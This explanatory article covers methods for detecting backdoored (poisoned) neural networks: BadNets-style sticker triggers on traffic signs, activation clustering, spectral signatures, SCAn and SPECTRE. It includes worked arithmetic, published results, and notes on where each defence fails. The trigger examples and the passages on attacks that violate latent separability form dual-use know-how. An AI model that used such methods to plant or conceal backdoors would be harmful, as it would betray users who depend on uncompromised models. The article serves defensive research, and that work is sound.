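# Detecting poisoned AI models from hidden-layer activations and decision boundaries

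## Poisoned models and what a check can inspect

Poisoning an AI model means altering its training data, its training process or its weights (the numbers that training sets) so that the model misbehaves as an attacker wishes. The usual result is a backdoor, or trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in an image, a phrase in a text or a topic. A backdoored model behaves much like an unpoisoned one on all other inputs. The number of defences has grown since 2018, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers that propose them. One family of defences searches for traces of the backdoor inside the model, either in the numbers that its hidden layers compute or in the shape of the surface that separates one predicted label from another.

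The practical worry is that models may be poisoned in the supply chain. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to malicious activity, including remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's computer. Microsoft had described a different backdoor technique for AI agents two days earlier. The company had not seen real attackers use that technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), but few organisations could rule out such an attack on the models they run. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, points out that many organisations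 take their models from vendors or open repositories and have little or no view of the training data. They can still inspect the model itself.

### From photograph to label

A traffic-sign classifier makes a convenient example, and Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one that sorts signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. (Their system also had to find the sign in the photograph, a step that does not matter here.)

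The photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, x, which record the brightness and colour of its pixels. Each hidden layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and puts each result through a simple non-linear function φ:

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i), with a_0 = x

The numbers in a_i are the activations of layer i. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to combinations of these. After the last hidden layer, L, one more table of weights turns the activations a_L into a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, a photograph might get probabilities of 0.97 for stop, 0.02 for speed limit and 0.01 for warning. The label is the class with the highest probability.

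Each possible photograph is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes. Where the boundary separates "stop" from "speed limit", those two classes tie for the highest probability. The distance from a photograph to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that would alter its label.

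Activations and boundary are closely related. Because the final scores are a linear function of a_L, stop and speed limit tie exactly where

(w_stop − w_speed) · a_L + (b_stop − b_speed) = 0

which is a flat surface in the space of last-layer activations. In the space of pixels the same boundary can bend in very complicated ways, since all the hidden layers lie in between. A check on activations and a check on the boundary thus examine one computation at different points, and it would be odd if a backdoor changed the labels of stickered signs without changing both.

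### What poisoned examples teach

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total mismatch between the network's predictions and the labels it was given, summed over all the training examples. Poisoned examples count toward that total in the same way as honest ones. Suppose that some of the training photographs show stop signs with a yellow sticker and carry the label "speed limit". Only the sticker distinguishes these photographs from those of ordinary stop signs. Predicting "speed limit" when the sticker is present lowers the total, with almost no added error on the other photographs, so the network learns the attacker's rule in the same way as it learns that octagons are stop signs.

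Gu and colleagues built a backdoored classifier that labelled 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they put an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the classifier labelled the image as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They then compared average activations on clean photographs and on photographs with stickers. In the last convolutional layer (a type of layer that applies the same small filters all over the image), they found three groups of neurons that were active if and only if the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Such a clear trace would help a defender, but its location varied between models. A backdoored model for recognizing handwritten digits had filters dedicated to the trigger in its first layer, while the traffic-sign models had none there.

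Poisoning leaves a trace in the model's decision boundary. A stop sign and the same stop sign with a sticker differ only in a small patch of pixels, yet they lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The region for "speed limit" must therefore come unusually close to the stop signs, at least in the direction of the sticker. Ordinary training can also leave such weak spots, called natural backdoors, without any attacker.

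The poisoned photographs in this example carry wrong labels, which makes this a dirty-label attack. The attacker changes both the image and the label, turning an example (x, y) into (x̂, ŷ) in the notation of Abad and colleagues. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the image, producing (x̂, y), and the label still looks correct to a human. A person looking through the training set could spot a stop sign labeled "speed limit", but a clean-label example has no such mismatch.

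### Why accuracy tests and file hashes miss a backdoor

A buyer would naturally test a model by measuring its accuracy on photographs the supplier has never had, and accept it if the accuracy reaches some target. Gu and colleagues assumed a buyer who does this, and their backdoored classifier would have passed. It classified 89.3% of clean signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model. The test photographs contain none of the stickers that trigger the backdoor, so the backdoor doesn't affect the score.

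The overall average hides a drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class. Accuracy on that class fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% with a different sticker, a picture of a bomb. A buyer with an unpoisoned version of the model might have questioned the drop, but without that comparison, 82.9% looks like normal accuracy for a moderately hard class. With a third sticker, a flower, overall accuracy on clean signs was 90.2%, slightly higher than the unpoisoned model's.

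Testing with stickered signs would expose the backdoor, but the buyer would have to know which sticker to use and where to put it. The same difficulty applies to much larger systems. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that backdoored language models behave normally under almost all conditions. A useful check therefore cannot assume that the defender knows the trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

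File hashes fail for a different reason, because they only detect changes made after the publisher hashed the file. A hash function turns a file's whole content into one short string, and changing even a single byte changes the string. If a downloaded model's hash matches the one the publisher posted, the file is the one the publisher hashed. But if the backdoor came in during training, the publisher, who may not know about it, computes a valid hash of a backdoored model. Gu and colleagues made this point about the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained image models. They also found that people made little use of the hashes. One model's posted hash did not match its file, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned this. Another 22 entries had no hash.

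Malware scanners have a similar limitation. A model consists of code and weights, and Microsoft treats tampering with the code as a familiar problem for which scanning is a first line of defence. A learned backdoor adds no code. It is a conditional rule spread across the weights, which look like any other tables of numbers. This is presumably what Banerjee, writing about the integrity of AI systems, means by saying that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model". The sticker neurons are a fingerprint of sorts, but not an obvious one, since Gu and colleagues needed photographs that included the sticker to find them.

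### Example, input or model

Papers on "backdoor detection" address at least three different questions, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

A check can look for poisoned examples in the training data. For instance, a company that has collected photographs of signs may want to remove the poisoned ones before it ships a classifier. It needs access to the training data, and if the check uses activations, it also needs a model to compute them. In practice, this often means training a model on the suspect photographs, removing those that the check flags, and training again. The check returns a list of the examples it flags as poisoned.

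Some checks test whether a particular input contains a backdoor trigger. In a car, for example, the system has only a moment to decide whether to trust the classifier's label for a camera image. The defender needs the running model, access to its hidden layers if the check uses activations, and usually a few clean inputs to establish what is normal, but not the training data. Such a check can catch a backdoor only when an input triggers it, so a model that raises no alarms for a month may still have a backdoor.

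A carmaker receives a finished classifier from a supplier and must check whether it is poisoned before installing it. The carmaker has the weights and perhaps a small set of clean photographs. Some checks also require a reference model that the defender believes is clean. If someone edited a backdoor into finished weights, the ideal reference is the original file. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's researchers consider that file necessary for detecting such edits reliably. If the model learned its backdoor during its original training, no clean original exists, so the defender has to compare it with another model, which will differ from it in many ways unrelated to the backdoor.

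Inspecting the training data is not enough to tell whether a model has a backdoor. An attacker can change the weights after the model has been trained on clean data, and a network trained on a set containing a poisoned photograph may not have learned the backdoor rule.

The field's terms are not much help in telling these apart. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) groups defences by whether they act before training, during training, after training, or when the model is in use. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, groups them by access. It uses "white-box" when the defender has both the training data and the model's internals, "gray-box" when the defender has only the internals, and "black-box" when the defender has only the outputs. However, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a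 defender with only the internals as white-box. It is safer to ask exactly what the defender has than to rely on these labels.

Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences in their review work on a finished model, a third intervene during training, and fewer than 5% work before training or combine stages. They also say it is standard to assume that the defender has a trusted set of clean examples. That seems reasonable for traffic signs, which anyone can photograph, but it is a stronger assumption when the defender's only examples come from the suspect dataset.

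### Measuring a check

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 photographs of signs, 200 of them poisoned, and a check on the training examples gives the following invented counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned photographs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean photographs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

The detection rate is the share of poisoned items that the check flags, here 180 of 200 photographs, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Many papers call these the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Even with these rates, only 180 of the 670 flagged photographs, or 27%, are poisoned, because clean photographs are so much more common.

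The items here are training examples, so the detection rate can't be compared with one from a test of whole models. In that kind of test, the items are poisoned and clean models, and a detection rate of 90% means that the check caught nine in ten of the poisoned models.

Most checks produce a suspicion score, and the defender flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so a paper can make either rate look good by itself. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. If two poisoned photographs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so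 the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A check that scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 5% of clean photographs score higher than every poisoned photograph and the other 95% score lower. The AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold that catches even one poisoned photograph also flags that 5% of the clean ones. With 9,800 clean photographs, that is 490 false alarms.

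The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, so it measures the attack rather than the check. For example, Gu and colleagues' classifier labeled 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Definitions of this rate also vary a little. Abbasi and colleagues' formula covers all test images, so it would count a stickered speed-limit sign correctly labeled "speed limit" as a success for the attacker. Gu and colleagues counted only stop signs.

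## Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two methods find poisoned training examples by using the activations of a network trained on the whole dataset, poison included. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) split each class into two groups according to its activations and then judge whether one of the groups is poison. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) rank the examples in each class by their distance from the class average along one particular direction and discard the farthest. Neither method needs trusted clean examples or knowledge of the trigger.

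Both methods assume that the poisoned and clean examples of one class form distinct groups in activation space, a property later papers call latent separability. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) notes that the assumption also requires each remaining class to form a single homogeneous cluster. A clean class that naturally falls into two groups will therefore look poisoned.

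When poisoned examples carry wrong labels, there are decent reasons to expect their activations to separate from those of clean examples. A network recognizes an ordinary speed-limit sign by its digits, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because of an octagon and a sticker. Chen and colleagues argue that this difference should show in the activations. Tran and colleagues add that training favours a network that amplifies the trigger, since the trigger alone can predict the label. In raw pixels, the sticker is a tiny change among large differences in light, angle and background, and when Tran and colleagues applied their method directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

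### Splitting a class in two

In activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, saves each example's last-hidden-layer activations as a vector, and groups the vectors by label. Chen and colleagues also tried including earlier layers, but on handwritten digits the last layer alone gave better detection rates.

Distances are not very informative in a space with thousands of dimensions, because a point's nearest and farthest neighbors end up at similar distances from it. The next step therefore compresses each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a technique for finding directions along which the data vary independently. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well.

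The defender then runs k-means with k = 2 on each class. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It searches for the split that minimises the total squared distance from the points to their centres.

Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on three datasets. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they inverted a few pixels in the corner of some images and labelled each altered image as the next digit up, so a 6 with the pattern was labelled 7. In the LISA set of American traffic signs, they repeated Gu and colleagues' attack on stop signs, using an image like a Post-it note as the trigger. They also added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative.

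On MNIST with 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned), was 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 of 15.8%. Activation clustering scored 100% on both measures for the traffic signs, at poison rates of 15% and 33%, and for the reviews, at 10%. Poison rates of 10% or less were too low to install the backdoor in the traffic-sign network.

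The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, but the accuracy limits it. If only 0.03% of the examples are on the wrong side, the false-alarm rate on clean digits cannot be above 0.05%, even with a third of the data poisoned. (The MNIST figures in fact fit a poison rate of one third better than the stated 10%. For images labelled 0, the accuracy was 99.89%, which at 10% would cap F1 at about 99.5%, and the table has 99.83%. Chen and colleagues found nearly identical results at 15% and 33%, so little depends on this.)

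But that very low rate measures only how well k-means divides a class that really has two parts, because every digit class in the experiment contained poison. A defender faces a mixture of poisoned and clean classes, most of them probably clean, and k-means splits the clean ones in two as well.

### Judging the clusters

Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether a cluster is poison. The one that needs the least computation uses the clusters' relative sizes. If an attacker has poisoned 15% of a class, one cluster should hold about 15% of the class, whereas a clean class tends to split more evenly. The defender picks the largest share that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and treats any smaller cluster as poison.

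Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the class is the average over all its points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart, while a value near 0 means that the split is more or less arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller cluster counts as poison.

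Exclusionary reclassification, the test that takes the most computation, trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify the cluster's examples. A network trained without the stickered stop signs should classify them as stop signs. The score is l/p, where l is the number of examples classified as their dataset label and p is the number classified as the most common other label. The default rule treats the cluster as poison if the score is below 1.

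Chen and colleagues applied the tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. They made the class "7, 8 or 9" by merging three digits. The table gives the poisoned value first.

| Class | Smaller cluster, share of class | Silhouette score | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
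| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0 / 9.4 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0 / 315.5 |

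Reclassification separates the two versions perfectly, with a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. The silhouette score does much worse. At a threshold of 0.10, it flags three of the ten clean classes and misses the poisoned warning signs. At 0.15, it raises no false alarms but misses three of the ten poisoned classes. The highest score is only 0.33, for a poisoned class, so the clusters are not tight and well separated even where k-means finds the poison almost perfectly.

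Relative size works if the defender sets the limit well. For most of these classes, any limit from 15% to just under 30% would work. But the poisoned part of the warning signs was 29%, and two clean classes had a smaller cluster of 30%, which leaves almost no room for a limit between them.

A person can also look at the clusters. For images, Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in each cluster, and the average of the poisoned "speed limits" was visibly a stop sign with a note on it. For reviews, they extracted each cluster's main topics. The larger cluster, with 4,798 reviews, had words like "bad" and "dull". The other, with 479, had "travelerthehors" (the software had cut off the word's ending), and also "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews.

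Once the defender has found the poisoned examples, they can repair the network by relabelling them with their true class and continuing to train. For a network trained on poisoned digits, this took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset for training from scratch. Test error on a mix of clean and poisoned digits fell from about a third to under 2%.

### Scoring examples along one direction

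Spectral signatures skip the clustering. For a class with n examples, let R(x_i) be the vector of activations for example i, and let R̂ be the average of these vectors. Subtracting R̂ from each vector and stacking the results as rows gives a centred matrix M. Its top right singular vector, v, is the direction of length 1 along which the class varies most, that is, the one that maximizes the sum of ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)² over all examples. Each example then gets the outlier score

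τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the average, measured only along v. The defender supplies an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned examples, removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from every class, and trains a new network from a random start on what remains.

The method assumes that any poisoned examples determine the direction v, because a group of examples that all lie far out on the same side stretches the class in that direction. Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of the activation vector and its projection onto a random direction. These worked less well, and the poisoned and clean images overlapped substantially on both.

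An example with ten points in a plane shows how the assumption can hold or fail. Eight clean points lie at (±1, ±0.1), two at each position, and two poisoned points lie at (0, 5).

The average of all ten points is (0, 1), since the clean heights cancel and the poisoned heights add up to 10. After centring, the poisoned points are at (0, 4), and the clean ones are at height −0.9 or −1.1, still one unit to the left or right. The squared horizontal distances add up to 8 × 1² = 8, and the squared vertical distances add up to 4 × 0.81 + 4 × 1.21 + 2 × 16 = 40.08. Because the points are symmetric from left to right, the cross terms cancel, and v is the direction with the larger sum, which is vertical. The poisoned points score 4² = 16, and the clean ones score 0.81 or 1.21. With ε = 2, the method removes three points, the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

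Now move the poison down to (0, 1.5). The average is (0, 0.3), and the same arithmetic gives the following.

| Poison at | Horizontal sum | Vertical sum | Direction v | Poison scores | Clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 8 | 40.08 | vertical | 16 | 0.81 or 1.21 |
| (0, 1.5) | 8 | 3.68 | horizontal | 0 | 1 |

The poisoned points are now exactly average in the only direction the method uses, so it removes three clean points and keeps both poisoned ones. The poisoned points are still easy to see on a plot, at a height of 1.5, while no clean point is higher than 0.1. For the method to work, the groups must be distinct and the gap between them must also outweigh the natural spread of the class, which in this example happens when the poisoned points are higher than about 2.2.

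Clustering can fail in the same way on these points. K-means separates poison at (0, 5) from the clean points, with a silhouette score of 0.81. If the poison is at (0, 1.5) instead, the best split puts the four clean points from one side in one cluster and everything else in the other. The silhouette score is still 0.65 because the left and right groups are well separated, but the smaller cluster contains no poison.

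### When the method provably works

Tran and colleagues state a condition under which the direction v does find the poison. They treat the class as a mixture, with a share ε of poison and a share 1 − ε of clean examples (ε is a share here, not a number of examples, and must be below one half). Let μ_D and μ_W be the average activations of the clean and the poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

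‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then the two groups are "ε-spectrally separable". This means that there is some threshold t for which fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the overall average along v, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie closer than t.

This happens because combining two groups whose averages differ by Δ = μ_D − μ_W adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the averages. In the ten-point example with the poison at (0, 5), the added variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 per point, which accounts for 40 of the vertical sum of 40.08. Once the added variance is well above σ², the direction of greatest variance must lie close to the line between the two groups, and the poison ends up far out along it. Because of the 1/ε in the condition, a smaller amount of poison needs a wider gap. With 10% poison, the averages must be almost 8σ apart, and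 with 5% almost 11σ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the ten points, σ² is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the condition requires a squared gap of at least 30. The method still works with the poison at (0, 5), where the squared gap is only 25. The definition is also a little loose, because it allows a share of just under ε of the clean examples to lie beyond t. Clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones, so that share can be nearly as large as the entire set of poisoned examples. A defender who removes everything beyond t could therefore lose about one clean example for each poisoned one.

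To check whether real networks meet the condition, Tran and colleagues recorded the three largest singular values for bird images with and without poisoned planes. Singular values measure how much a class varies along each of its main directions. They were 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for the birds alone, and 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 with the planes included. The second and third values of the poisoned class almost match the first and second values of the clean one, as if the poison had added one new direction at the top and pushed the others down a place. Cats poisoned with cars show the same pattern.

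Even so, a rough calculation from the paper's statistics suggests that the lemma does not cover these experiments. The poisoned planes shifted the average by 6.19. If there were 500 of them among 5,000 birds, the squared gap between the groups was about 4,600, but the lemma's condition requires nearly 19,000. The proof therefore explains why the method tends to work, but a defender can't use it as a guarantee.

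### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of classes, such as airplane and bird. For each pair, they drew a coloured pixel, an X or an L on images from one class and added them to the training set labelled as the other. They added 250 or 500 images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. The network was a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and they took the activations from a layer near its end. Here are some of the results for 250 poisoned images.

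| Target class | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same images on an unpoisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

In 9 of the 16 runs in the main table, the method removed every poisoned image. Its worst result was on the bird class, where it removed 77% of the poisoned images and left 57 of 250. Retraining still removed the backdoor, presumably because 57 images were too few to install it. Across a longer list of attacks, the attack success rate after retraining was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than for an unpoisoned network. Accuracy on clean images stayed between about 92% and 93%.

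The method did worst where the backdoor was weakest. This makes sense if the trace it detects and the backdoor have the same cause, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger would amplify it less. This failure matters less to someone who only wants a clean network than to someone who wants to identify the poisoned files and find out who supplied them.

A second network type, VGG, gave similar results with 500 poisoned images. For many of those attacks, 250 were too few to install the backdoor.

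### Benign outliers and mixed classes

The ten-point example treats the two points at (0, 5) as poison, but the calculation doesn't use that label. If they were clean photographs of an unusual sign, they would still score 16 and the method would remove them. This was one of the main worries in the reviews that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, published with *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). One reviewer still rated the paper just below the acceptance threshold after reading the reply to the first round of comments, objecting that nobody had tested whether benign outliers, or classes made of several distinct groups, would cause the algorithm to make mistakes. A class called "mammals", for example, might contain bears, dogs and cats. The reviewer didn't think varied dog breeds were an adequate test, because there is a spectrum of breeds between a Great Dane and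 a chihuahua. Another reviewer also asked for experiments on sub-populations.

The published paper has one such experiment. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoned it with cars. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they instead poisoned the car class with pets, at most six poisoned images remained.

Chen and colleagues had similar success with their merged digits. When the class "7, 8 or 9" contained poison from the digits 4, 5 and 6, the clusters were 99.9% accurate. They were 100% accurate on warning signs, a varied class that includes pedestrian crossings, road dips and traffic lights, with poison from two other classes. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the network must learn to tell a 6 from a 7, which have different labels, but not a 7 from an 8, which share one. Natural groups inside a class therefore blur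 together, while poison keeps some features of its original class. The explanation seems plausible and fits their plots, but it depends on the poison being mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, there may be no other class for the poison to resemble.

These experiments address the worry about mixed classes better than the one about outliers. Merging two large classes produces two large groups, but neither paper tests benign outliers from a small group, such as thirty photographs of a rare sign. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, again including Mądry, argue that no purely statistical test could distinguish benign outliers from poisoned examples in general. They pasted pictures of hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the resulting network tended to classify images containing hats as cats. But an ordinary dataset can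 also include cats wearing hats. They conclude that a trigger is just another feature unless we make assumptions about what the clean data or the trigger look like. Latent separability is one such assumption. It holds for a broad range of attacks, but attackers who know about this kind of defence have designed attacks that violate it.

It can also fail without such an attacker. *PiDAn* (2022) examined last-layer activations from networks trained on ImageNet photographs and on traffic signs, and found that clean and poisoned examples had similar correlations with the top direction, much as in the ten-point example with the poison at (0, 1.5). The choice of layer also matters. *FLARE* (2024) plotted the activations of 2,000 training images, a tenth of them poisoned, at different depths. With one attack, the poisoned images were separate from the clean ones in the early and middle layers but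 mixed with them in the deeper layers. With another, most layers showed no clear separation. Chen and colleagues based their advice to use the last hidden layer on tests with small digit images, and it doesn't seem to hold everywhere.

### Removing a fixed share

The spectral signatures method removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from every class, regardless of whether the class contains outliers or how well its groups separate. It therefore discards data even from clean classes. The scores only rank examples against others with the same label, and the method has no threshold below which it treats a class as clean and leaves it alone.

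Suppose a defender of CIFAR-10 allows for 500 poisoned images. The algorithm then removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, 7,500 in total. If one class contains 500 poisoned images and the algorithm catches them all, it also discards 7,000 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 14%. If the dataset contains no poison, all 7,500 are clean and the rate is 15%. The list of removed images looks much the same in both cases, so the defender cannot tell from it whether there was an attack.

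Tran and colleagues accept this because they want a network without a backdoor, and the retrained networks were as accurate as before. However, average accuracy on ten balanced classes can hide errors on rare examples. The removed images come from the extremes of each class, so rare but legitimate examples are more likely to be among them than typical ones. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features that matter for accuracy on new data appear in only a few training examples. A traffic-sign dataset could lose most of its snow-covered signs this way with little change in overall accuracy.

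More cautious settings flag more clean data. The documentation for the *art.defences.detector.poison* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that originated at IBM, lists an expected poison share of 0.33 and a multiplier of 1.5 as the defaults for spectral signatures. Multiplied together, these would flag almost half of every class. The module also includes a version of activation clustering that treats the smaller cluster as poison, which would flag a large part of each class even when the data is clean.

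Setting the share lower requires a good estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, think a defender is unlikely to know this. They studied models that process program code and found that the usual settings for spectral signatures were not the best in two thirds of their attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poison, the attack success rate after removal and retraining was still 100% when the removal used the usual settings, but 4.29% when it used better ones. The share of poisoned examples removed was only weakly related to whether the retrained model still had its backdoor, so a high detection rate alone is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

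A size limit can keep activation clustering from flagging every class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class, and ran this on unpoisoned data as a control. The method raised no false alarms on 4,708 chest X-rays in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10 it raised none in three of five runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 clean images, or 3.46% and 3.00%. Tamang doesn't explain these false alarms. The numbers would fit a single class of 5,000 whose smaller cluster fell below the limit, since 1,731 is 34.6% of 5,000. Two of Chen and colleagues' ten clean classes had 30% clusters, so the same limit would have flagged them too.

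The 35% limit also causes clustering to miss poisoned images when they make up too much of a class. Tamang relabelled the poisoned images as members of one class. When 5% of all CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, 2,500 poisoned images joined the 5,000 clean ones in that class. They made up a third of it, just under the limit, and clustering detected 96% of them. At 10%, poisoned images made up half the class, and clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs.

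Spectral signatures failed on the same data, with an AUROC of 0.545 for individual images, although the networks' backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. The likely reason is the position of the class average. When poison makes up a small share of a class, the average is close to the clean examples and far from the poison. When the two groups are equally large, the average is halfway between them, so both have about the same squared distance from it.

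## Four activation checks compared on the same attacks

Both 2018 methods miss the poison in the ten-point example when it lies at (0, 1.5), because they follow the largest variation in the data, which runs from left to right. But the clean points vary little in height, so the poison's height is extreme by comparison. Two methods from 2021, SCAn and SPECTRE, account for this by measuring distance relative to how much clean activations normally vary in each direction.

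### Testing for a second group

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Demon in the Variant*, introduced SCAn, a statistical test of whether two groups explain a class's activations much better than one. It treats each activation vector as

r = μ + e

where μ is the typical vector of a group and e is random variation with a normal distribution. The covariance matrix S of e records how much the activations vary in each direction. A clean class has one typical vector, while a poisoned class has two, one for the clean examples and one for the poison. As *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) spells out, SCAn assumes that both groups have the same covariance.

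The defender runs a trusted clean set and the whole training set through the network, and estimates S from the clean set alone. For each class, the defender then fits one group and two groups, following the steps in *Demon in the Variant*, and compares them with a likelihood ratio:

J = −2 log (L₁ / L₂)

L₁ and L₂ measure how probable the observed activations are under the best single group and the best pair of groups, respectively. A large J means two groups fit the activations much better than one, and the defender treats a class with an unusually large J as poisoned.

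If every point belongs entirely to one group, J is roughly how much splitting the points into groups reduces their total squared distance to their group averages, with distances measured in standard deviations of the clean points. In the ten-point example, that standard deviation is 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The eight clean points alone give J = 8 when split into left and right groups. Adding two poisoned points at (0, 1.5) raises J to 360, and the best split then separates the poison from the clean points. K-means misses this poison because it doesn't scale distances by the clean spread.

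### Whitening before scoring

SPECTRE, by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, keeps the idea of Tran and colleagues that poison stretches a class in one direction, but rescales the activations first. The defender estimates the average μ and covariance Σ of the clean examples and replaces each vector x with

Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

This step, called whitening, makes the clean examples vary equally in every direction, so any direction that still has unusually large variation is suspicious. In the ten-point example, it keeps horizontal positions the same and multiplies heights by ten. The clean points move to (±1, ±1) and the poison to (0, 15), which is now by far the largest deviation in the data.

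The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so the ordinary covariance of the whole class includes the poison. Whitening with it gives every direction the same variance, including the one where the poison should stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a small number of odd examples can't change much.

Medians are a simple way to do this for the ten points. The median height is 0.1, and the median distance from it is 0.2. The median horizontal position is 0, and the median distance from it is 1. The two median distances are decent estimates of the clean spread, even though they use all ten points. SPECTRE's estimator is more complex because it estimates a full covariance matrix in many dimensions. The table repeats the earlier arithmetic with each way of rescaling.

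| Rescaling | Horizontal sum | Vertical sum | Direction v | Poison scores | Clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3.68 | horizontal | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of all ten points | 10 | 10 | undetermined | – | – |
| Median distances of all ten points | 8 | 92 | vertical | 36 | 1 or 4 |
| Standard deviation of the clean points | 8 | 368 | vertical | 144 | 4 or 16 |

Without whitening, the method finds the poison only if its height exceeds about 2.2. With whitening based on the true clean spread, a height of 0.17 is enough.

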